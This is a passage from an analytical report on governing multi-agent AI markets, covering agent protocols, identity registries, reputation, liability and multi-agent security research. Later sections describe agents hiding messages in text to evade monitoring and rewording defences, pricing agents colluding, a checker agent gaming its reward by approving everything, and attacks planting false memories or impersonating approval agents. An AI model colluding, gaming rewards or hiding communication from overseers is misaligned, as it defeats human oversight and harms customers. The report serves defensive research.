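Limits on each firm don't prevent the first of these dangers. Suppose 40 firms each cap their selling at $100 million a minute. If their models produce different signals, some firms sell while others buy. If all the models signal a sale at once, the firms could sell $4 billion in one minute without any of them exceeding its limit. That is nearly as much as the fund in the Flash Crash set out to sell in total. A trading halt could interrupt the selling, but the models might produce the same signal again when trading resumed.

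The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, has been updating the general rules on algorithmic trading for both trading venues and firms. In April 2025 it proposed that venues consider a share's liquidity, price level and volatility when setting circuit breakers, and base any changes to the settings on statistical evidence where possible, according to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025). Its February 2026 briefing for national supervisors covers firms, with subjects including pre-trade controls and outsourcing, according to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026).

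Neither firm controls nor market rules show regulators how many firms depend on the same model. An exchange can see that 40 members are selling at once, but not whether they all rely on the same model. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use, and identified reliance on a few suppliers as a particular concern.

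## Protocols, identity and reputation as common ground

A registry that listed the model behind each agent would show regulators how many firms depend on the same supplier. Security engineers want the same information so that when someone finds a flaw in a model, they can tell which agents use it. Several other proposals for agent populations work as both a security control and a market rule. Most of them rely on shared protocols and on knowing who is behind each agent.

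### One measure with two functions

Suppose a restaurant owner allows her purchasing agent to spend at most $2,000 on chairs. This is a security control, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can't spend more than that. It also affects bargaining. A seller that can verify the limit won't hold out for $2,200, but one that would have accepted $1,500 may now ask for $2,000. The owner would do better if sellers could check only that her agent has authority to pay the agreed price. The engineers who build that check are also setting a market rule.

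Request limits are similar. Limiting each customer's requests would protect the overloaded booking site described earlier and share out its tables more fairly, but the site would have to know which customer each agent belongs to.

The overlap is only partial, since some measures are purely security controls, such as encrypting a customer database, and others are purely market rules, such as the EU's cap on card fees.

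*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) uses the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems outside the agents that influence how they interact. Chan compares it to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. Agent infrastructure has three functions: attributing actions to particular agents or people, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. Companies have made the most progress on shaping interactions, mainly because they can't do business without a common format.

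### A purchase through MCP and A2A

Developers download the software kits for MCP, which connects agents to tools, more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). More than 150 organisations support A2A, which lets one agent delegate work to another, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

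Suppose the restaurant's agent orders 20 chairs from a furniture maker it has never dealt with. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the A2A side of such an exchange in detail.

1. The furniture maker publishes an "agent card" at a standard address on its website. This file describes what its sales agent can do, how to reach it and how to authenticate.
2. The restaurant's agent reads the card and uses the first connection method on the list that it supports. It sends a message asking for 20 chairs by Friday.
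3. The sales agent opens a task with its own ID and reports the task's state as "submitted", then "working". It could answer a simple question without opening a task.
4. The sales agent now uses MCP to check the stock. It asks the maker's inventory server which tools are available and calls the one that looks up chairs.
5. If the sales agent needs a delivery address, it changes the task's state to "input required" and waits for the restaurant's agent to reply. A separate state covers missing credentials.
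6. The sales agent sends an order confirmation, which A2A calls an artifact, and marks the task "completed". A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected. Any further message about a finished task produces an error.

The restaurant's agent never sees the fourth step. Under A2A, it has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plans. Payment goes through a separate system.

### What the protocols leave out

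Neither protocol sets enforceable limits on what agents may agree to, keeps auditable records or detects collusion. The current versions bring other improvements. A2A 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts both protocols. A signature can show that the furniture maker issued the card, but not that its claims are true. MCP's July 2026 version has stricter authorisation for web connections. It will remain current until at least March 2027, the target date in the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

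A2A enforces rules about the form of an exchange, such as which messages can follow one another, but it can't stop the sales agent from charging $95 for a $40 chair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also leaves most decisions about permission to others. For example, in a draft extension for file transfers that the MCP project described in November 2026, the user approves each transfer. If no user is present, the agent follows its own policy.

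This division of labour is reasonable, since a single protocol meant for every kind of business can't contain the right limits for each. Someone else has to impose them. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's blog post, describes one option, a gateway that a company places in front of its agents to authenticate callers, limit their requests and show them only approved agent cards. A marketplace could run such a gateway for all its sellers.

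A record good enough for an audit would have to be complete, hard to alter and open to someone other than the two parties. A2A tasks have an ID and a history, but if the restaurant's copy shows a price of $75 a chair and the furniture maker's shows $95, there is no third copy to settle the dispute.

MCP's developers are phasing out the protocol's own logging. According to the AI Alliance, the replacements are local error output and OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Companies may well get better logs, but each still decides what to record and who can see it.

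The July version also removed sessions, which had linked an agent's successive requests to the same server. Nwodo and Garg (2026) warn that operators can no longer rely on the connection to carry context from one request to the next. An operator that wants to show that different requests came from the same agent now has to record an identity with each one. The project's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that clients identify themselves on every request, but doesn't require it.

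Detecting collusion would take more than better logs. The pricing agents in the earlier experiments coordinated through public prices, so a perfect record of their A2A messages would have been empty. Letting rival sales agents read each other's plans could even make it easier for them to keep prices high.

### What an agent identifier ties together

An agent identifier is a persistent, verifiable label that ties an agent to a responsible person or organisation, called its principal. It needs a cryptographic key to show that a message came from a particular agent, a registry to connect the key to the identifier and the identifier to the principal, and a separate authorisation to show what the principal allows the agent to do. A thief who copies the key can pose as the agent even if the registry is accurate, and an agent with a genuine key can still exceed its authority.

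NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent acted. Other agents carry digital tokens that grant access to whoever holds them. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Tokens should be short-lived and narrow in scope, and some existing protocols also make the sender prove that it holds a matching key.

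A company can issue identifiers to its own agents and revoke them when an employee leaves or a project ends. This is harder with consumers' agents, because a shop has little control over how they identify themselves. According to NIST, work on credentials that tie these agents to their users is at an early stage.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. The project's first phase doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. These agents matter most in an open market. NIST continued its series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

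PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government also has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the most concrete proposal for open markets, which came from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. A third-party registry would link each agent to its principal and issue the agent a pseudonymous identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would reveal little on its own, but an injured party could ask the registry to trace the principal.

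The agent can also register a profile that lists its underlying models, the tests they have undergone, its provider, its principal and the scope of its authority. A business that deals with the agent can ignore all this, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. The same record would support both security standards and market or mechanism design.

| What the registry records | Use as a security control | Use in a market rule |
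|---|---|---|
| The agent's key | Reject impostors | Attach a sale or a complaint to the right agent |
| The principal | Contact the operator during an incident | Collect a stake, or ban an owner and not just one agent |
| The scope of authority | Block unauthorised purchases | Assure a seller that the buyer will honour the deal |
| The underlying model | Find every agent with a known flaw | Measure how far a market depends on one supplier |
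| The agent's copies | Revoke them all at once | Apply one spending or request limit to the whole group |

Keeping track of copies may be the hardest part. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can follow agents as they split, multiply and merge, whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Security and market rules also need identity information to last for different lengths of time. A stolen credential that expires in 15 minutes is of little use to a thief, while one that lasts a year stays dangerous until everyone who accepts it learns of the theft. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that many of the risks come from poor "trust governance", including weak ways of revoking credentials, rather than from faulty encryption. Market rules rely on bans and reputations, which are useless if they disappear after 15 minutes. A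 registry can meet both needs by issuing short-lived credentials linked to a permanent record of the owner.

### How reputation works, and what it misses

A reputation system collects reports on past transactions, attaches them to an identifier and shows a summary to the next customer. One simple method adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each agent's record, so that a few lucky jobs don't look like proof of quality. An agent that did 98 of 100 jobs well scores 99/102, or 97%. An agent that did all five of its jobs well scores 6/7, or 86%, and a new agent scores 50%.

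An owner whose agent's reputation score has fallen to 20% can discard the agent and start a new one at 50%, unless customers can connect the new agent to him. A marketplace that can't make that connection could give all newcomers a very low score, which would make starting again less attractive but would also punish honest newcomers. An honest newcomer who can afford to post a stake could earn trust sooner.

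The score may also describe a model that the agent no longer uses, because an owner can replace the model and keep the identifier and its 97% score. If the profile lists the model, customers can at least notice the change, and a marketplace could give less weight to jobs done with the old one. Resetting the score after every update would leave no agent with a reputation, because small updates are so common.

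Fake customers are another weakness, since an owner could register 100 of them to praise his agent. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would tie each identity to a key inside a physical device, so 100 fake customers would require 100 devices. If each device costs $30, that comes to $3,000, which would discourage petty fraud but not someone who expects to steal $50,000.

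Even an honest reputation system covers only what customers can judge. The restaurant owner can report that her chairs arrived late or broke, but she cannot tell that three furniture makers' agents have kept the price too high.

### Why operators may not adopt these measures

Companies benefit from adopting MCP and A2A because these protocols let their agents reach more tools and customers, but monitoring and careful identity checks mostly benefit others. In comments to NIST, two industry coalitions warned that trust in agentic commerce will erode without strong accountability (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). They may be right, but a company can benefit from that trust without doing the monitoring or identity checks itself.

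Economists call this a public-good problem. Suppose monitoring costs a firm 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to each of ten firms, including the one that pays. The total benefit is 30, but no firm buys monitoring because each would spend 10 to gain 3, whatever the others do. If all ten bought it and the benefits added up, each would pay 10 and receive 30.

A marketplace could solve this by requiring monitoring, or by offering a discount of slightly more than 7 to firms that install it. A very large firm might install it without either. If one company owned four of the ten firms, a single purchase would cost it 10 and bring it 12. Large platforms are therefore the most likely to build shared monitoring voluntarily, and they would probably control it afterwards.

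Identity checks, by contrast, are a weakest-link problem. Suppose a marketplace accepts identifiers from 50 registry operators, and an attacker needs only one that registers him under a false name. If each operator is secure with probability 99%, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 50 are secure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To raise it to 95%, each operator would have to be about 99.9% secure.

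Here, what an operator gains from better security depends on how secure the others are. Suppose 50 operators share a system that is worth $1 million to each of them if it is completely secure, and one operator can improve its own security from 90% to 99% for $50,000. If the other 49 are already at 99%, the improvement is worth about $55,000 to that operator, so it will pay. If they are all at 90%, the system will almost certainly fail anyway, and the improvement is worth only about $500. Everyone investing and nobody investing are therefore both equilibria.

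This difference affects the choice between security standards and market rules. In the weakest-link case, a voluntary standard with trustworthy audits might be enough, because each operator is willing to comply once it expects the others to. In the monitoring case, a firm does better by letting the others pay even when it knows they will comply, so firms need to be required or paid to monitor.

Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI developers regularly publish "model deployment cards" on how their models behave in use, including attempts by agents to collude inside the company. They argue that once one developer publishes a card, others will face social pressure to follow. But the first developer to disclose collusion attempts may look worse than rivals that disclose nothing, so the proposal is more likely to work if large customers start asking for the cards.

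A better route may be to put accountability into software that companies want anyway. NIST similarly argues that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one. Protocol updates can change behaviour in this way. According to Ghumare, A2A 1.0 rejects some message sequences that version 0.3 tolerated, and developers have had to fix their agents. A later version of MCP could likewise require clients to identify themselves. However, A2A servers can still support version 0.3 for older clients, and a similar exception in MCP would let anonymous clients avoid the new rule.

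### Objections to registering agents

A registry that can trace every agent could also reveal what its owner buys and from whom. Hadfield and colleagues would therefore make the identifiers "pairwise", which in existing identity systems means that a user has a different pseudonym for each business. If the restaurant's agent shows each furniture maker a different identifier, the makers can't combine their records to track its orders. Sensitive information would stay with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

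This works well against tracking by shops, but it makes reputation harder to establish. The furniture makers can't combine their complaints either, unless the registry does it for them, which requires the registry to know more. Disclosure may also stop being voluntary if most shops turn away agents that won't show a full profile, and a profile that includes a spending limit would weaken the owner's bargaining position.

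Another worry is that the registry's operator could remove an agent from every participating market at once. This would help against fraudsters, but an operator that also sells agents could use it to shut out competitors. The IETF draft borrows a solution from internet domain names, where one body sets policy, another runs the registry and competing companies sell registrations. A later version of the draft includes a procedure for moving an identity between registrars.

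That would protect owners from a bad registrar, but not from the registry. An owner who dislikes GoDaddy can move a .com name to Namecheap, but Verisign runs the registry for all .com names. Several competing registries would each have less power, but there would be more registries that could be compromised. If each registry is 99% secure, the chance that all of them are secure is about 95% with five registries and 61% with 50. A handful of registries with a right of appeal seems a sensible compromise.

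Registration could also shut out small developers, because much of its cost is fixed. If testing and registration cost $5,000 a year, a company whose agent completes 100,000 sales pays five cents per sale, while a developer with 100 sales pays $50 per sale. Hadfield and colleagues would require more of agents only when more is at stake, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash. An agent that only compares prices might need no identifier. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that very strict limits on payments could drive agents to less regulated systems, such as cryptocurrencies.

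Finally, criminals will forge or rent identities. A business can detect a forgery by checking the signature against the registry, but renting is harder to detect. If a student registers an agent honestly and then lets a stranger use it for $100, every check succeeds. Even a key that nobody can copy from its device doesn't help if the student leaves the device connected and passes on the stranger's requests. If the stranger then used the agent to steal $50,000, the registry would lead investigators to the student, who probably couldn't repay it.

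A marketplace can reduce the damage by capping what a new owner's agents may spend until they have a good record or a large enough stake, much as a bank gives a new customer a low credit limit. With a cap of $500, the stranger would have to rent 100 identities to steal $50,000. Renting them at $100 each would cost $10,000, so the theft would still be profitable unless the marketplace noticed it early.

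## Who can act and who is liable

A marketplace can cap what newcomers spend because every trader has accepted its terms. A business that meets the same agents on the open internet has no such power over them. Reid and colleagues built their framework around this difference, sorting deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or a platform has set. In open environments, the agents have no common authority.

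An organisation changes tier by deciding where to deploy an agent, not by making the agent more capable. It can also change tier without noticing. For example, a company may build a help desk for human customers, thinking it controls every agent involved, and customers may then start sending their own agents.

Claims agents appear in all three tiers of the framework, so a car insurer can show what changes at each boundary.

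### The insurer's own agents

Suppose the insurer uses one agent to sort incoming claims, another to assess them and a third to check the assessments. Most failures at this tier are mistakes that pass from one agent to the next. The sorting agent might describe a claim in a loose paragraph that leaves out the date of the accident, and the assessor might guess it instead of asking. The checker may not catch the error if it runs on the same model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

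The insurer can apply every control itself. It can make the sorting agent fill in a form with fields for the policy number, date and amount, so that a missing date stops the process. It can run the checker on a different model, log every step, and make sure shutting down one agent also shuts down any agents it created. It can also limit how many decisions each human reviewer has to approve in a day.

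Some problems remain even with this much authority. Nobody has a good method for testing a whole group of agents, which adapt to one another and behave differently from run to run. Risk assessors are used to approving a list of activities, but no list covers everything a general-purpose agent might do. Further training may make models' reasoning unreadable to people. Companies rarely publish the failures they find internally, so other companies have little chance to learn from them.

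### Garages on a shared platform

The insurer now joins a platform where garages' agents quote for repairs. The insurer's agent uses "authorised" to mean that the garage may inspect the car, but the garage's agent interprets it as permission to start work. The garages' agents may also exaggerate the damage, settle on high quotes or pass on a malicious instruction. The insurer can't read these agents' logs, change their instructions or switch them off.

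The platform can use its agreement with members to define "authorised", prohibit collusion, and require joint tests and incident reports. It can also use its software to reject incomplete messages, verify who owns each agent, compare quotes across all garages, and suspend a member.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the order. Instead, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process, unless the marketplace allows a cooling-off period.

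Competitors would have to cooperate to solve the open problems at this tier. Agent suppliers may adopt incompatible standards, and rival firms have no established place to test their agents together over long periods.

### A claim from a stranger

Suppose one of the insurer's customers hits another car, and the other driver's AI agent files a claim. The other driver has not signed the insurer's policy or the platform's terms. The claim may be genuine, or it may be one of a hundred a fraudster has filed under different names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

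Reid and colleagues offer the insurer two options. It can restrict its own agent so tightly that a dishonest claim can do little damage, for example by letting the agent copy details into a form but not approve payments. Or it can give the agent more freedom and join voluntary schemes for identity and reputation, preferring to deal with agents that have also joined. They call the second option polycentric governance because several independent authorities share the governing. This option suits a purchasing agent better than a claims agent, since an insurer probably can't reject an injured driver's claim just because the driver's agent lacks a credential.

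Polycentric governance also depends on institutions that don't exist yet. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents the way Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. No reputation system in use copes adequately with fake identities. Nobody can stop a failure spreading across several platforms, and an operator that tried might not have legal protection for the business it interrupted. Nobody can see enough of the agent population to notice a small group of agents gaining control of the services the rest rely on, though this danger is mostly theoretical so far.

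The insurer loses most of its instruments at the first boundary, where the platform takes over many of them. The platform loses its instruments at the second boundary.

| Instrument | The insurer's own agents | Garages on the platform | A stranger's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an agent's instructions | The insurer | Each garage, though the platform can set requirements | The stranger |
| Read the full record | The insurer | The platform, if members must share their logs | Nobody |
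| Test all the agents together | The insurer | Members jointly | Nobody; the insurer can only simulate strangers |
| Fine an owner or withhold a deposit | Unnecessary | The platform | Only a court or regulator |
| Exclude an agent | The insurer | The platform | The insurer can refuse to deal with it, if the law allows |
| Reverse a payment | The insurer, before the money leaves | The platform's dispute process | Usually only a court |

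### Why blame is hard to assign

Courts and regulators appear in the last column because the law applies even to people who haven't agreed to anything. But an agent can't own property or be sued, so a court must find a responsible person or company behind it. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* found no case that directly addresses the question.

Suppose an insurer's agent asks a valuation company's agent what a car is worth, that agent consults a third company's agent, and the insurer pays the driver far too little. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that no human chose this combination of agents, and that the insurer may not even know which ones took part. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it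 doesn't settle which of the three companies has to pay. Srinivasan proposes a mandatory record of every handover between agents, which would help a great deal here.

Even a perfect record doesn't always establish liability. In the earlier example of the overloaded booking site, 300 agents each made four requests a minute, and the site could handle 1,000. Without any one of those agents, the site would still have received 1,196 requests a minute and failed. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action, and here every owner can truthfully say that it would. English law sometimes accepts a "material contribution" to the damage instead, but according to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), that principle applies only where there are several wrongdoers. An owner whose agent made four requests a minute may not have done anything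 wrong.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list further obstacles. When agents collude, there may be no human intention for a court to find. The lack of intention matters in criminal law but less in negligence, which requires only carelessness. In other cases every component works as specified, so a claim that depends on a defective product may fail.

The second obstacle may become smaller in Europe. A new EU directive on product liability, which takes effect in December 2026, will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The directive's test for a defect includes the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside the product. A court could therefore find an agent defective because of how it behaves with other agents. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses,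 so it won't help shoppers who overpay.

Some harm is visible only in aggregate. Suppose booking agents crowd a hospital's appointment system, and the share of patients who are treated too late rises from 2% to 3%. Among 100,000 patients, 3,000 are then treated too late instead of 2,000. The agents have harmed about 1,000 people, but each of the 3,000 can show only a one-in-three chance of being among them. Civil courts normally require a probability above one-half, so all 3,000 could lose.

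In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harms under English law. Its overall theme is that existing principles are sufficient, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). That may be true when one company's system injures one person, but for harm involving several agents, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the Taskforce left open how contracts that divide liability in advance would fit with the law of negligence. The platform's agreement can decide whether the insurer or the garage pays for a misunderstanding between them, but it can't settle the claim of a pedestrian injured by a badly repaired car.

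### Four ways to decide who pays

Under fault liability, a company pays if it was careless. This could include carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) compares to negligent hiring. Fault liability gives security standards more force, because a company that ignores a widely used standard will struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The main objection is that the victim gets nothing if everyone was careful. Companies could also cite their compliance with a standard as a defence against harms the standard doesn't cover. For example, two retailers whose agents kept prices high could both point to a clean security audit.

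Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recommends it for harms that "many hands" produce, and would put the cost on whoever is best placed to prevent them. Whether anyone prevents the harm can depend on who is liable. Suppose ten firms' agents cause $100,000 of harm a year, and any one firm, or the platform they use, could prevent all of it for $15,000. If each firm is liable for a tenth, prevention saves it only $10,000, so no firm will pay for it alone. If the platform is liable for everything, it will spend the $15,000 to avoid paying $100,000.

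*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a similar test, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Both tests would often select a platform at the federated tier, but in open environments there may be no good candidate. Critics of strict liability usually object that it makes companies too cautious. *The Agent Economy* (2026) warns that owners who bear full liability will control their agents so tightly that the agents become much less useful. That is a real drawback for a shopping agent, but tight control may be what the law should encourage for an agent that can move large sums of money.

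Joint and several liability lets a victim recover the whole amount from any one responsible party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives an example with $100,000 of damage, in which the company that deployed an AI system is 20% at fault and its user 80%. If the user has no money, the company pays the full $100,000. If the victim is also 10% at fault, the victim recovers at most $90,000.

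Joint liability spares victims from chasing many small defendants, but a company can end up paying mostly for someone else's mistake. On a platform, the insurer could respond by working only with garages that carry insurance. It can't check a stranger in the same way, and may never find them to recover their share. Joint liability also doesn't help when nobody is liable, and it doesn't fix the incentives of the ten firms above. If all ten are solvent and split the bill equally, each still saves only $10,000 by preventing the harm.

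A legislature could instead name one party in advance. Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the delegating agent is mainly responsible, unless the developer can show otherwise. This would suit the valuation of the driver's car, but not collusion, where no agent delegates to another. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity for what its employees do together. But a firm has assets and managers, and a loose group of agents has neither unless a platform makes its members pay into a compensation fund.

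An insurer can pay the victim before anyone has settled who was responsible. *The Agent Economy* describes a scheme in which the insurer does this and then tries to recover the money from the liable party. The standard objection is moral hazard, since an insured company has less reason to prevent harm. Insurers can reduce this problem by making the company pay part of each loss, or by covering only companies that meet a security standard.

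Correlated failures are harder to insure than independent ones. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and the same flaw causes every claim, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is $10 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs much larger reserves in the second. Insurers are also adapting slowly. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, law professor Anat Lior said they will probably clarify whether ordinary policies cover AI only after a big loss.

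Companies that collude profit from the harm they cause. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that some legal scholars want courts to make AI developers give up profits gained unjustly at others' expense, and courts could apply the same principle to sellers. In the earlier example of two firms that restricted output, collusion earned the firms 225 more in total and cost customers 787.5. Taking away the 225 every time would remove the reason to collude, but it would cover less than a third of the customers' loss. A court would also have to find the profit unjust, which is difficult while matching a rival's public prices is generally lawful.

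### Does the tier decide between security and market rules?

Reid and colleagues mainly argue that the available controls, and who can apply them, depend on the tier. A stronger claim would be that the choice between security standards and market rules depends on the tier, not the kind of risk. A firm that owns every agent can give them orders, so it doesn't need fines. A platform needs penalties and incentives because its members have conflicting interests. In open environments nobody can impose market rules, so each firm has to protect itself.

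Overpriced repairs show how the remedy for the same risk changes with the tier. If the insurer owned all the garages, it could tell their agents to quote the cost of the work, then check the logs to confirm that they did. On the platform, the operator could hide each garage's quotes from the others and fine garages that collude. With unknown garages, the insurer could cap its payments and ask for several quotes.

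Collusion inside the insurer's own system doesn't fit. Suppose the insurer trains its checking agent with a score of 1 for each claim it approves and 0 for each claim it sends back, because returned claims cause delays. The checker then scores best by approving everything, including the assessor's mistakes. Both agents have verified identities, and neither has exceeded its permissions. The insurer owns both agents, but it has created a bad equilibrium and needs to change the payoffs.

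The insurer could audit 5% of approvals and deduct a penalty D from the checker's score for each mistake the audit finds. Approving a faulty claim would then score 1 − 0.05 × D on average, which is worse than sending it back if D is more than 20. The insurer should probably set this up before the agents start work, since the penalty in Cahyono's experiment came too late to change agents that were already colluding.

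The insurer's management can change both agents without asking anyone, which is the defining feature of singular governance. A defender of the stronger claim could argue that the assessor and the checker might still count as belonging to two organisations with different interests, since Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to be a division or even a team. But then we would have to know that the agents' interests conflict before we could choose the tier, so the choice would depend on the kind of risk after all.

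Attacks also pose a difficulty for the claim. A malicious instruction that spreads between garages requires the same filtering, isolation and verified messages as one that spreads inside the insurer. The platform's role is to make every garage adopt them. Which remedy works therefore depends largely on the kind of risk, and the tier determines who can impose it.

Tiers can also change. The driver who files a claim has accepted no platform's terms but is still subject to fraud law, and a legislature could require agents that file claims to carry a registered identity. Shipping changed in a similar way. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, note that ships now operate under international treaties and use a tracking system that reveals their ownership and position, although no single government controls the sea. Agents will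 be harder to bring under such rules because, unlike ships, they never have to enter a port, where a government can enforce them.

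## Research agendas that try to join the two communities

Rules for agents would depend on registries, shared tests and protocols that someone would first have to build. Since 2025, several research programmes have worked on this, most of them drawing on both multi-agent security and cooperative AI. They have produced definitions, funding and some early tools, but very little that is binding yet.

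### An earlier collaboration

Security researchers and game theorists have worked together before. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe "security games", in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker, knowing the plan, picks the best target. ARMOR, a system based on this idea, was in use at Los Angeles International Airport by 2008.

Suppose one guard protects two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and an attack fails if the guard is there. If she always stays at A, the attacker chooses B and gets 1. If she splits her time equally, the attacker chooses A and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If she picks her terminal at random, with a 75% chance of picking A, the attacker expects 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 at A and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 at B. No other plan leaves the attacker with less, and she can publish the 75% figure without weakening the plan.

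However, the plan depends on knowing what the attacker wants. An attacker who values terminal B at 5 would expect a payoff of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. Security engineers usually prefer defences that work against any attacker, and this preference still separates them from economists.

Halpern and Pass, whom Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also cite, added the cost of computation to the idea of an equilibrium. Suppose a loophole in a marketplace's rules would earn an agent 50, but the computing needed to find it costs 80, so no agent gains by looking. If cheaper models reduce the cost to 40, agents will start looking, although the rules haven't changed. Security engineers think similarly about the cost of an attack.

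### Two agendas from a small circle

In their 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues approach the subject from the field of cooperative AI. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), they call for safety research that goes beyond single systems and for many kinds of organisation to share in governance. Later agendas have built on Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, starts from security, and three of its authors are affiliated with OWASP. They published it in May 2025 and greatly expanded it in April 2026. They define the field to include designing the protocols and environments in which agents interact, and they name incentive design as one of the sources for this work.

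The governance section of the 2026 version treats the security of a whole ecosystem as a public good. This security agenda takes its main evidence on enforcement from a simulated cartel, the *Institutional AI* experiment, in which published rules and fines reduced market division but a prohibition in the prompt did not. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude from this result that prohibitions don't bind agents under pressure to optimise, since a prohibition worked in Keppo and colleagues' simulations.

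The two agendas share an author, Schroeder de Witt, and are also linked through the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's grant of £166,370 to the University of Oxford for 2021–2023 made his postdoctoral position there possible. It now also has a grant area called *Multi-Agent Security*, for research on how well cooperation survives a few malicious agents and on how several AI systems together can get around safeguards that work on each one alone. The agreement between the agendas is therefore partly among people who already work together.

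### Collusion that monitoring can't find

The most useful argument in *Open Challenges* is about the limits of detection. Agents can hide messages inside ordinary text (steganography), and an obvious defence is to have another model reword everything they send each other. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a test of this with a team of agents that writes simple computer games. The team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts without rewording, 4 with it, and 3 when the rewording took account of the context, yet some hidden channels still survived.

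Fines would fail here too, because an enforcer can't punish agents for messages it can't find. The remaining option is to set limits that hold whether or not anyone is colluding, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call "environment-level guarantees". For example, if ten purchasing agents can each spend at most $500, they can't spend more than $5,000 in total, even if they secretly coordinate. The spending limit is again both a security control and a market rule.

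In a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues, an assistant planned travel by dealing with outside agents. The researchers put three filters, or "firewalls", around the assistant. The first turned free-form requests into a fixed format for the task, the second held back any personal data the task didn't need, and the third checked each proposed action against learned policies. Leaks of private data fell from 70% to under 2%, and attacks that deleted calendar entries fell from 45% to zero.

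The filters also nearly eliminated subtle upselling. A company that pushes a more expensive hotel room is trying to earn more and isn't an attacker in the usual sense, so the filters worked against both malicious outsiders and self-interested sellers. However, they protect only the assistant that has them, and their rules came from simulations of travel planning, so other tasks would need their own simulations.

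### A framework modelled on human society

Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, also want security to cover interaction, but they borrow more from social and legal institutions than from economics. They work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University of New South Wales. They argue that existing security frameworks treat agents as software and so overlook harms such as manipulation.

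The "4C" framework has four layers. Core covers the software and data an agent runs on, Connection covers communication and trust between agents, Cognition covers beliefs and goals, and Compliance covers law, ethics and institutions. The running example is a group of agents that responds to security incidents. One sorts alerts, another gathers logs, a third proposes or applies a fix, and a fourth makes sure serious steps have approval.

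An attacker could damage the Core layer by planting a false memory that a certain kind of alert is always harmless. At the Connection layer, an attacker could impersonate the fourth agent and approve a dangerous step. An honest mistake can also spread there if agents repeat one another's mistaken summary of a log until it looks like a consensus.

This is a good way to find threats that a list of software flaws would miss. But the agents in the example are all supposed to want the same thing, so the example doesn't show how the framework would deal with rival sellers, whose owners profit from the harm.

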